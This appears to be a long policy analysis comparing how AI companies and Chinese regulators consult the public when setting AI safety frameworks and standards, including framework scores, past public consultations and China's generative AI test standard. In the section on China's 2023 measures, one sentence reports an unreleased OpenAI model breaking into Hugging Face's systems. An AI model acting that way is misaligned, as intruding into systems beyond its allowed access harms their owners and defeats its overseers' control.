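Stelling and colleagues' assessment for SaferAI, a French non-profit, provides the most detailed evidence on what companies promise. They sorted their 65 criteria into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. Within each group, they gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important.

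A company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. 0% means that the framework does not mention the matter, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, and 100% that it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher proposed each score, and two others checked all 780 for consistency.

One criterion is whether developers "engage in public consultations or seek guidance from regulators where available" when deciding how much risk is acceptable. For full marks, a framework must include a structured process for gathering the public's views on risk tolerance and specify when the company is required to get input from regulators.

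Almost every company scored 0%. Google DeepMind received the industry's highest score, 10%, for mentioning "relevant high-quality research" and "information shared through industry forums" in its framework.

These scores measure only written commitments, so a company that privately consulted regulators, or surveyed the public without having promised to, would still score 0%. The scores can also overstate what a company does. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. Scoring involves judgement, but even a generous scorer could hardly find a public consultation in a document that doesn't mention one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of the same twelve companies by the evaluation group METR, found that all of them had provisions on accountability and on updating their policies, but it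 did not list public consultation among its nine elements.

### Outside input to the 2026 frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published new documents since then. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Document | Input from outsiders | Who handles changes |
|---|---|---|
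| Anthropic, July 2026 | Independent experts review some of the company's risk reports | The chief executive and the safety policy's responsible officer propose them, and the board approves them |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | The company "may" ask experts and other stakeholders | The legal team oversees them, and board-level bodies see the important ones |
| Google, April 2026 | Research and industry forums, and governments or others "where appropriate" | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review them |

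None of these procedures for changing a framework includes a period for public comment. Anthropic and Google don't name any outside reviewer. OpenAI says it may use feedback from the US government, the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum when identifying risks. The two governments can claim to speak for some of the people at risk, but the forum represents AI companies.

OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for important changes within 30 days of making them, so the public might not learn of a looser limit until a month after it takes effect. When it published the new document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, but it has since begun to rewrite that framework. Google's new version keeps the wording about research and industry forums that earned it 10%.

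Anthropic goes furthest on outside review. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Outside review is compulsory if two conditions hold:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research.
- The public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge whether they agreed with Anthropic's conclusions.

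The reviewers must have relevant expertise, reasons to be candid and no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but since April 2026 it has needed approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board.

Such reviews could give Anthropic more process legitimacy, because an expert who had seen the evidence could publicly call its reasoning poor. They are a weaker source of input legitimacy, because a few experts do not represent the people at risk, and the chief executive and responsible officer still make the decision. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic's proposals for legislation include assigning assessors to companies at random, but its own policy does not include random assignment.

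Anthropic also decides when the duty to arrange a review begins. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced in a stock market filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, but the compulsory review depends on whether Anthropic concludes that a particular model has met the threshold.

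Readers did help to clarify that threshold. According to Anthropic (2026), people pointed out that the version published in February could refer either to doubling the pace of AI progress or to doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company specified that it meant the pace of progress. Suppose that the computing power used in training and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which makes for a ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace would mean fitting two such years into one:

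9 × 9 = 81

Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less than an 81-fold improvement, so a company could reach the doubling sooner. Anthropic said the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance. Readers' comments still improved the policy, and a published draft would have let them comment before it took effect.

That February version was a complete rewrite. The person who led the work wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they had pushed for the change for about a year. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Those people had a reasonable claim to be heard before Anthropic changed the policy, whatever the merits of the new one. The current policy does not guarantee them a hearing, since it allows Anthropic to publish a new version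 on the day it takes effect.

Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The company's chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that AI's risks depend on the choices of the people who build it "and the societies that govern it". Anthropic needed nobody's permission to pause, but ending the pause will expose other people to risk, and nothing in the policy's governance rules requires it to consult them first.

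### What companies have asked the public

The best-known exercise is Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a set of written principles. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to find out which principles Americans would choose:

1. The organisers recruited about 1,000 adults, who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region.
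2. Participants used Polis, an online tool, to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.
3. Anthropic's researchers removed duplicates, reworded the popular statements as principles and trained a research model on them.

The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, but gave more weight to objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on the public's principles performed about as well on knowledge and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less social bias. The effect on Anthropic's products was small. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the company trained a model it released on one of the public's principles, which asked for answers accessible to people with disabilities.

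OpenAI began by paying other people to design consultations. In 2023, its Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applications, gave them $100,000 each and required each to involve at least 500 participants. OpenAI suggested questions such as whether an AI assistant should give medical advice or how it should discuss public figures. One team, led by Andrew Konya, helped Americans develop guidelines on medical advice, vaccine information and wars. Between 75% and 81% of those asked supported the guidelines. The process took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000. OpenAI had said the experiments would not bind it, and afterwards set up a team to build on them.

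That work led to a consultation on OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In August 2025 the company reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their preferences. Participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. It rejected other suggestions, including one to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, which it feared would enable large-scale manipulation. OpenAI made the final decision on each suggestion, though it may well have been right to reject that one.

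For its 2023 Community Forum on generative AI, Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and recruited 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read balanced briefing materials, debated in small online groups and questioned experts, and they answered the same questionnaire before and after. Most thought it acceptable for chatbots to draw on past conversations and behave in a human-like way, provided that users knew about it. Ovadya and colleagues class Meta's Community Forums as a source of advice on its policies and products that does not bind the company.

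Google DeepMind ran a smaller project called STELA, which held discussions with members of four under-represented groups in the United States about how an AI system should respond to them. Stanford has since organised a forum on AI agents, held in the United States and India for several companies, including Meta and Cohere. Questions about agents are more relevant to catastrophic risk, because people may want an agent to ask permission before it does something irreversible, but a rule about when to ask is still a rule about the agent's behaviour.

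OpenAI came closest to asking about risk itself in 2023, when it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on a separate survey of about 1,000 Americans. Participants compared pairs of statements about what mattered most in making AI safe. One of their main concerns was over-reliance on technology people do not understand. Their rankings could help a company decide which dangers to test for first, but not how safe a model must be before release, because someone can rank pandemics above fraud without saying how large a chance of a pandemic they would accept.

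### How a model should behave and how much risk to run

None of these exercises included a question about what probability of catastrophe people would tolerate. Public agreement that a chatbot should never help anyone build a biological weapon does not answer that question, though a company might argue that it does. The rule sets a goal, and no company can guarantee that its model will always meet it.

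Suppose that people make 10,000 serious attempts a year to get such help from a model, and that its safeguards stop 99.9% of them. Ten attempts then succeed:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

If each successful attempt has a 1-in-10,000 chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people, the yearly chance of such an attack is about 1 in 1,000. Safeguards that stopped 99.99% of attempts would cut that chance to about 1 in 10,000, but they might also block more doctors and vaccine researchers. People who voted for the rule could still disagree about which safeguards to use.

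A consultation could put that choice to people directly. Giving them the same questionnaire before and after discussion, as Meta does, would help show whether they had considered views on small probabilities or were guessing.

### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues have devised a scale that measures how much power an organisation gives to a democratic process. They call a process democratic if it treats its participants as equals at an essential stage. They modelled the scale partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The last column below applies the scale to a company's limit on catastrophic risk.

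| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Executives set the limit alone |
| 1 | Advises the company, which chooses when to ask and what about | A citizens' panel recommends a limit, and executives decide what to do with it |
| 2 | Writes a decision that applies unless the company changes or vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand | The panel's limit takes effect unless executives reject it on grounds they published in advance |
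| 3 | Makes a binding decision, as long as it is feasible | Executives must apply the panel's limit |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a condition set in advance arises | A panel meets every time a model crosses a danger threshold |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place, with checks and balances | Public bodies control the whole procedure for setting limits |

Collective Constitutional AI arguably reached Level 1, because the public's principles informed Anthropic's work. It did not reach Level 2, because Anthropic had not set rules beforehand for merging, rewording, accepting or rejecting the public's proposals. A binding promise to adopt the results would have raised the exercise to Level 3. Level 4 would have required a commitment to repeat it under stated conditions, such as before each major release, and Level 5 would have also required Anthropic to give up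 control over those conditions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is at Level 0 on this scale. The readers who noticed the ambiguous threshold gave useful advice, but they were people who happened to read the policy closely and write in. The outside reviewers would be experts the company had chosen. Consulting either group would not be a democratic process in Ovadya and colleagues' sense. To reach Level 1, Anthropic would need to ask a representative group how much catastrophic risk the company should accept, even if it then ignored the answer.

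A high level does not guarantee a good process. The Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms, which puts it at Level 4 for those cases, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess whether participants are representative, well informed and given time to deliberate, and whether the organisation can legally bind itself to the result. They warn that giving power to a poor process may lock in a bad decision.

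They also suggest that a company has the strongest moral reason to share power when its decision burdens outsiders who cannot easily avoid the burden, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of consulting people. Their examples include the safety thresholds that a model must meet before release. A chatbot's manner meets these conditions less clearly, because a user who dislikes it can often switch to another chatbot. Companies have mostly consulted people on questions like this, where the case for sharing power is weaker.

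### Consultation without power

Critics argue that this kind of consultation can give a company authority it has not earned. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American planning scholar Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as a form of tokenism when nothing ensures that officials will act on what they hear. In 2020, Mona Sloane and colleagues made a similar criticism of participation in machine learning, which they warned could become "participation-washing". A company could advertise that thousands of people helped shape its AI and give the impression that they also approved the risks.

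A company's control over which questions it asks may matter even more than its freedom to ignore the answers. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that power includes the ability to keep an issue off the agenda. If a company asks the public whether a chatbot may seem human, but never whether it should release a model with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, it keeps the second decision for itself, however carefully it listens on the first. The company may not intend this, since product teams tend to ask about products.

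Ovadya and colleagues reply that organisations have to learn how to consult people before they can safely hand over decisions, and that trying too much at once can backfire. Several of them work at Meta or at organisations that run or promote such consultations, so they have an interest in the work continuing, but their argument is good. A binding assembly on AI would need to recruit people in many countries, translate their discussions, brief them fairly and turn their views into usable rules, and the company exercises have tested ways to do most of this. Critics can also use the Democracy Levels to expose exaggerated claims, because a company that calls a Level 1 exercise "democratic governance" has to explain why it kept the final say.

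The reply supports consultation as practice for something stronger, but practice on everyday chatbot behavior may not prepare people for questions about rare disasters. The reply also becomes less convincing the longer companies avoid those questions. Cost is a weak excuse, because even if Konya's process cost ten times as much for a question about catastrophic risk, it would come to $100,000, the size of one of OpenAI's grants in 2023. Time is a weak excuse too, since his process took two weeks, and Google and OpenAI promise to review their frameworks at least once a year.

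A company might fear that people would demand a limit too strict for it to release anything, or one so lax that the company would be embarrassed to follow it. It could reject either, as OpenAI rejected the suggestion about political content, but it would have to do so in public. Anthropic could try such a consultation before it ends its pause. It could ask representative panels in several countries what level of risk they would accept from the release of its next model, and publish their answers alongside its own decision. Its executives would still decide, but the public could see how far they had departed from the panels' advice.

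## Public consultation on AI rules in China

The CAC normally has to publish a draft of a binding AI measure and allow about a month for public comment before issuing it. TC260 usually allows two months for a national standard. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise no similar consultation when they change their safety frameworks. The Chinese procedures therefore give the rules some process legitimacy that company frameworks lack. But TC260 does not seem to have invited public comment on its AI Safety Governance Framework, the document in which it deals most directly with catastrophic risk.

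### How the CAC makes a measure

The CAC follows a procedure for all central government departments, which China's cabinet revised in the State Council's *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017). The main steps are:

1. An office within the CAC proposes a measure. The CAC may also ask the public for ideas.
2. The CAC adds the project to its annual plan and publishes the plan.
3. CAC staff write a draft. If the subject is specialised, they may bring in experts or commission a university or social organisation to write it.
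4. The CAC publishes the draft with an explanation, unless the law requires secrecy, and generally takes comments for at least 30 days.
5. The drafters send the text to the CAC's legal office with a summary of the opinions they received. The legal office checks how they dealt with the main objections, and whether the measure conforms to "core socialist values".
6. The CAC's leaders decide on the measure at a meeting, and its director signs it.

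The duty to consult has some force, because the legal office can send back a draft if the drafters skipped the comment period. Drafters must also hold a public hearing, when one is needed, on a measure that greatly affects people's rights, attracts wide public concern, and either divides opinion or upsets major interests. A measure that set a limit on catastrophic AI risk would seem to qualify.

The procedure is weaker after people submit comments, usually by email or post, because the CAC has no duty to publish them or reply. Jamie Horsley, a scholar of Chinese law, called this "particularly disappointing" in *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (The Regulatory Review, 2018), because the Party and the State Council had both endorsed giving the public feedback. She pointed out that drafters already explain their choices to the officials who review the text,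 so explaining them to the public would take little extra work. The woman in Chengdu can tell the CAC what she thinks of a draft, but she cannot find out what Alibaba asked for or why the CAC agreed. American federal agencies generally post comments online and must answer the significant ones.

The 2017 revision also gave the Communist Party a formal role in rule-making. Departments must carry out the Party's policies when they make rules, and must report major economic and social measures to the Party organisation at their own level. Horsley was troubled to see the Party written into state law, though she thought the revision as a whole was progress. The CAC is already tied directly to the Party, because the same staff also work as the office of the Party's cyberspace commission.

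A separate procedure applies when the State Council itself issues a regulation, as it might if China adopted general rules on AI. According to Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026), the government revised that procedure in May 2026 to speed up regulations that are urgent and limited in scope.

### How TC260 makes a standard

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *国家标准管理办法* (Administrative Measures for National Standards, 2022) sets out the steps for making a national standard. Companies, government departments and individual citizens can suggest a standard. Once the national standards authorities approve the project, a drafting group under TC260 writes the text and TC260 posts it online for comment, generally for at least 60 days. The drafters then record in a table how they handled the comments, and the table goes to the committee's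 reviewers. If the committee approves the text, the national authorities number and publish it.

Committee members can block a standard by voting against it. Under China's 2017 rules for technical committees, at least three-quarters of the members must vote on a standard. It passes if at least two-thirds of those voting support it and no more than a quarter oppose it. If 60 members vote, 16 can block a standard that the other 44 want. People who send in comments cannot block a standard, however many of them object, although they may persuade some members to change their votes.

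TC260 also publishes practice guides, which are quicker to write and rank below national standards. In January 2026 it opened four of them for comment at once, including one on general principles for the security of AI applications, according to Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026), a monthly list of new rules. People had only two weeks to comment on a guide for web browsers that use AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on AI Browser Security Practice* (2026).

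### The generative AI measures of 2023

The generative AI measures are the best example of how much a Chinese draft can change. The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023, a little over four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and took comments until 10 May. In July it issued a much looser final version, which took effect on 15 August. The table compares the draft, as translated in AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with the final text.

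| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only, with an exemption for organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public |
| Accuracy of answers | Content must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
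| Training data | Providers must ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Correcting a model | Providers must filter out prohibited content and retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Providers must act promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
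| Security assessment | Every service offered to the public | Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that other laws do not cover | No amount given |
| Political content | Content must reflect core socialist values and must not promote subversion of state power | Same substance |

The duty of accuracy shows why developers objected. Suppose that a chatbot answers 10 million questions a day and gets 99.9% of them right. Under the draft, its provider would still have broken the rule thousands of times a day:

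10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

No company could have met that standard. In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum held during the comment period, Kimball Chen pointed out that language models learn patterns and have no inherent grasp of truth. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, noted that the draft's stated scope included research, although almost all its duties fell on service providers. She asked whether later versions would resolve this mismatch, and the final text did by exempting research.

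Some objections did not lead to changes. Toner also doubted that a developer should be responsible for everything that other companies' applications produce with its model. The final measures still treat companies that offer their models through a programming interface as providers, and still hold providers responsible for content.

The CAC has not explained whose comments persuaded it. The final text most closely matches the views of a group of seven Chinese scholars. Before that text appeared, Sun and Zeng reported in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that the scholars wanted security assessments only for services that could actually sway opinion or mobilise people. The final text contains almost exactly that limit. Sun and Zeng also reported that companies and lawyers doubted whether anyone could guarantee the truth of training data taken from the open internet, and the CAC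 softened the clause on that point too.

A match between a request and a revision does not prove that one caused the other. On 28 April, during the comment period, the Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of artificial general intelligence as well as to its risks. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final measures, including the ministries responsible for industry and for science and technology. Sun and Zeng note that these two ministries were responsible for promoting AI. The ministries may have wanted the same changes as the companies, and they could press for them inside the government. The outside criticism most likely succeeded because powerful people inside the state already agreed with it.

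The revision also left regulators plenty of discretion. *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About AI and Democratic Values* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) argued that the draft's vague terms gave officials substantial leverage over technology companies. Companies can more easily take "effective measures" than achieve perfect accuracy, but officials still decide what counts as effective. The narrower rule on security assessments may have changed less than it seems, since officials also decide which services can shape opinion. Developers had registered more than 700 generative AI models with the CAC by the end of 2025, according to China Briefing.

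For catastrophic risk, the most important change was probably the exemption for AI that a company does not offer to the public. The exemption spares universities a pointless burden, but it also covers a developer that trains and tests a dangerous model on its own premises. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems had not been released. If a Chinese developer's unreleased model did the same, cybersecurity laws might apply, but the generative AI measures would have placed no duties on the developer beforehand. Someone may have warned the CAC about this in 2023, but the CAC did not publish the comments, so outsiders cannot check.

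### Consultations in 2025 and 2026

The CAC and TC260 have consulted often since then:

| Text | Type | Comment period |
|---|---|---|
| AI security standards system 1.0 | TC260 plan for future standards | 26 January to 21 February 2025 |
| Human-like AI services | CAC measures | 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026 |
| Digital virtual humans | CAC measures | Until 6 May 2026 |
| Grading of AI applications | National standard | 15 July to 13 September, almost certainly 2026 |
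| AI browsers | TC260 practice guide | 29 July to 12 August 2026 |

China Briefing gives 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments on the grading standard and calls the 14-month window unusually long. The year is probably a mistake, because 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the consultation opened on 15 July 2026, and 60 days is the normal minimum for a national standard.

The rules on human-like services cover chatbots that imitate a person's character and form emotional bonds with users. Under the draft, providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a human would have to take over if a user spoke of suicide. The rules on virtual humans cover digital figures such as presenters who sell goods in online broadcasts. People with no technical training can have useful opinions on both subjects. But both sets of rules, like most of the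 American companies' consultations, concern how AI should treat its users.

The draft grading standard is more relevant to catastrophic risk because it covers risks to computer systems and the physical world. A commenter could argue about how likely a mass-casualty attack must be before an application belongs in the "extraordinarily major" grade. But TC260 had already settled the basic approach to grading in version 2.0 of its framework, ten months before it published a draft standard. The consultation also did not cover which grades are too dangerous to allow.

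### The frameworks

There is no sign that TC260 opened any version of the AI Safety Governance Framework to public comment before publishing it. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024) lists 1 September 2024 as the date version 1.0 was both proposed and enacted. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the official *Science and Technology Daily*, describes version 2.0 as the government's joint work with professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies, and does not mention the public. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement of version 3.0, names two of the bodies that worked on it, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre. TC260 usually publicises its consultations, but the announcement does not mention a comment period.

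TC260 did not have to hold a public consultation on its frameworks. They are guidance, so neither the 30-day rule for binding measures nor the 60-day rule for national standards covers them. As a result, the public can comment on how often a chatbot should tell people to take a break, but not on the text in which TC260 discusses systems beyond human control. OpenAI could similarly defend not consulting the public on its Preparedness Framework, which it calls a guide to its own actions.

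People could comment on version 1.0 indirectly. In January 2025 TC260 published its plan for the standards needed to carry out that version, and SESEC (2025) reports that TC260 took public comments for just under four weeks, including the Lunar New Year holiday, when much of China stops work. TC260 also revises the framework every year, so criticism of one version could influence the next, just as readers of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* helped to clarify its threshold. But in both cases readers can object only after TC260 or Anthropic has published its decision.

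In version 3.0, TC260 calls for governance in which all parts of society participate actively and interact effectively. Publishing a draft of the catastrophic-risk norms it plans to study would be an obvious way to find out whether there is a consensus on them.

### Seats at the drafting table

Companies can influence AI rules without waiting for a public comment period. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Huawei, signed voluntary AI safety commitments. Ten of the 17 also had input into the 2025 security standards for generative AI, so the state was not the only author of rules that regulators would later use to judge these companies.

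Companies can take part in writing AI standards in several ways. TC260 asks organisations to volunteer as drafters, and China Briefing reports that it did so in July 2026 for documents on AI security in finance, healthcare and broadcasting. A working group on AI security discusses drafts before the public sees them. Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026) reports that the group held its third full meeting of the year on 18 July at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading research institute, to discuss standards that would soon go out for comment. Companies also write industry standards outside TC260. Sun and Zeng found that more than 40 organisations, including Baidu, SenseTime and Xiaomi, had drafted China's first industry standards for assessing generative AI products, which Sun and Zeng regarded as part of an effort by the big companies to influence policymakers.

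There are good reasons to include these companies, since a standard that sets a test needs engineers who know whether the test can be run, and some of the best Chinese engineers work for AI developers. The arrangement is also better than the one planned for the American Standards Authority for Frontier AI, because a public body has to approve what the companies propose. In that respect it is closer to the second coal law, which the US Supreme Court accepted in 1940, than to the first. But the commission that reviewed American coal prices answered to an elected Congress, while the bodies that approve Chinese standards don't answer to anyone voters could remove.

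The rules for technical committees are meant to prevent any one interest from controlling a committee. Members may represent producers, sellers, users, consumers or the public interest, and no group may hold more than half the seats. However, government departments, research institutes and testing bodies can all count as representatives of the public interest. A committee could therefore satisfy the rule without including anyone the public chose, or anyone from a group that wants AI development to slow down.

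Academics are more independent than companies and sometimes have considerable influence, as the seven scholars' proposal suggests. They can publish criticism that an official would keep private. But a university expert who helps draft a standard is there because the state values their knowledge. Chauncey Starr gave technologists the same role in a democracy, and it leaves open who should decide how much risk to accept.

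### Research on consultation without elections

Political scientists have shown that public consultation in China has some effect on policy. In 2008 the government published a plan to reform healthcare and received more than 35,000 comments in a month. Yoel Kornreich compared comments with the revised plan in *Authoritarian responsiveness* (2019) and found that officials responded in particular to the health workers who would have to carry out the reform. That makes sense, because a hospital reform fails if doctors will not cooperate with it. The CAC has a similar reason to listen to AI developers, who must build the filters and run the tests, but much less reason to listen to the woman in Chengdu, since the measures can work without her help.

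People with little to offer the government can still get its attention by threatening trouble. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with welfare payments to more than 2,000 county governments through the governments' websites. About a third replied to a plain request. Hinting at a protest or a complaint to higher officials raised the reply rate by eight to ten percentage points, while claiming to be a loyal Party member made no clear difference. Answering one person's question about welfare is much easier than changing a national rule, so the experiment may overstate how well such pressure would work on the CAC.

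Investors can win larger concessions on draft rules than most public commenters can, and win them faster. In December 2023 China's video game regulator published draft limits on spending by players. Shares in Tencent fell 12% in a day and those in NetEase about 25%. The next day the regulator promised to study people's concerns, and in January, after the comment period ended, the draft disappeared from its website. A strict draft limit on catastrophic AI risk would threaten the value of many of the same companies, but no share price would reflect how much the people it protected stood to lose without it.

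Consultation can also increase support for the government without changing any rules. In *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits* (2017), Rory Truex showed a random group of Chinese internet users the National People's Congress's online system for commenting on draft laws. They became more satisfied with the government and thought it more responsive than people who had not seen the system, but only if they were less educated and had little access to politics. Learning that the system existed was enough to increase the government's sociological legitimacy among these users.

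Baogang He and Mark Warren offer the best-known theory of why an authoritarian government would consult the public. In *Authoritarian Deliberation* (2011), they distinguished participation in governance, where people help solve a particular problem, from participation at the level of the regime, where they can affect who holds power. China had expanded the first kind while keeping the second closed. Consultation gives leaders information, cooperation and some legitimacy, and they can limit it to subjects they choose. He and Warren thought this could either strengthen authoritarian rule or, over time, give people habits and expectations that pushed the country towards democracy. The Party has since tightened its control over politics, which makes stronger authoritarian rule look like the more likely outcome for now.

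Within those limits, people can have a great deal of influence. In 2005 officials in Zeguo, a township in Zhejiang province, gave about 250 randomly chosen residents a list of 30 possible building projects, only some of which the township could afford. The residents read briefing papers, talked in small groups, questioned experts and ranked the projects. Many came to favour sewage treatment over grander projects, and the township paid for the projects the residents ranked highest. The residents had more power over the township's projects than participants in Anthropic's or OpenAI's consultations had over those companies' chatbots.

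TC260 could use the same method for catastrophic risk without any change to China's political system. It could tell a random group of citizens the range of expert risk estimates and the benefits at stake, then ask them which applications were too dangerous to allow. The main practical obstacle would be getting candid answers, since people who hide their doubts about the government from pollsters might hide their views here too. The group would need secret ballots and a credible promise that nobody would suffer for what they said.

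That promise would be hard to believe after what happened to some critics of another CAC draft. In July 2024 the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security invited comments on a national system of online identity numbers. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, compared the system on social media to fitting a monitor to everyone's behaviour online. Her post disappeared while the comment period was still open. The government adopted the system the following year and said its use was voluntary. Lao could have emailed the same argument to the CAC, but then other people could not have read it and responded.

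A 2013 study of millions of Chinese social media posts by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors often left harsh criticism of officials online but removed posts that might bring people together to act. A comment system based on private emails follows the same pattern, because it lets people object individually without bringing them together.

Xi, TC260 and Chinese scientists all discuss catastrophic AI risk in public, so the subject is not forbidden in China. Someone who told TC260 that a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of disaster was too high would probably be in little danger, and might be heard if enough engineers agreed. Organising a campaign arguing that the Party had no right to decide what chance is acceptable would be far more dangerous.

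## Whether the rules serve the public or their authors

AI companies and China's party-state both decide which outside comments to act on, so either could write rules that protect itself more than the public. One way to check is to ask whether each provision would make a catastrophe less likely or less deadly, and whether its author would lose money or power without it.

A rule can serve both the public and the company or government that wrote it. A company that secures its model's weights keeps them from terrorists and competitors, and the public is no less safe because the company also benefits. The worrying provisions are those that protect only their author or that protect the author by exposing everyone else to more risk.

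### The 31 risks in China's generative AI standard

China's main standard for chatbots has a great deal in it about politics, discrimination and privacy, and almost nothing about catastrophe. TC260 released its forerunner, a technical document called TC260-003, in February 2024 to support the generative AI measures. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China issued the national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in April 2025, and it took effect that November. Both documents contain the same list of 31 risks. Developers test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which has a minimum number for each risk:

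| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, invading privacy | 140 |
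| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical or financial answers | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130, so developers choose the subjects of the other 870 questions. They should update the bank at least once a month. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft, attributes the monthly updates to changing censorship directives.

The first group is only partly political, since few people anywhere want a chatbot to promote terrorism or ethnic hatred. But a ban on harming the national image mainly protects the ruling party's hold on power. It could also prohibit a truthful answer about a badly built dam.

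Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, examined a set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard. An important contributor to the standard had helped write them. By his account, they test whether a model recognises that:

- advocating human rights can threaten state power
- Taiwan's democratisation undermines national unity
- academic research or public art can be a form of terrorism and extremism
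- negative opinion of China abroad can endanger national security

None of these would help prevent a pandemic or a cyberattack. The question about art also shows that a category that sounds like protection against violence can cover much more than that.

The scoring does little for catastrophic risk either. A tester draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. Only two of the risks come close to mass death: promoting terrorism or extremism, with at least 50 questions, and endangering someone's health, with at least 20. If a developer wrote no more than that, they would make up a small share of a 2,000-question bank:

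70 / 2,000 = 3.5%

A model could fail all of those questions and still score about 96%. It could also fail every question on subversion, but developers have to run a second test on political subjects. This test has at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those the tester draws. The questions need to cover only the first two groups of risks. Those groups include promoting terrorism, but someone could ask for help growing a dangerous virus without promoting anything. The library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords must include at least 200 for each risk in the first group, but it need not include any for risks outside the first two groups.

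Developers also need 500 questions that a model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. It therefore can't pass by staying silent about politics, and has to discuss the political system in terms the authorities accept.

Meeting the standard may not be enough to launch a service. Bit Wise reports that officials run their own tests before approving a model, and that provincial regulators often want better scores than the standard requires. NetEase, which sells compliance services as well as games, advised developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions and aim for a 97% refusal rate.

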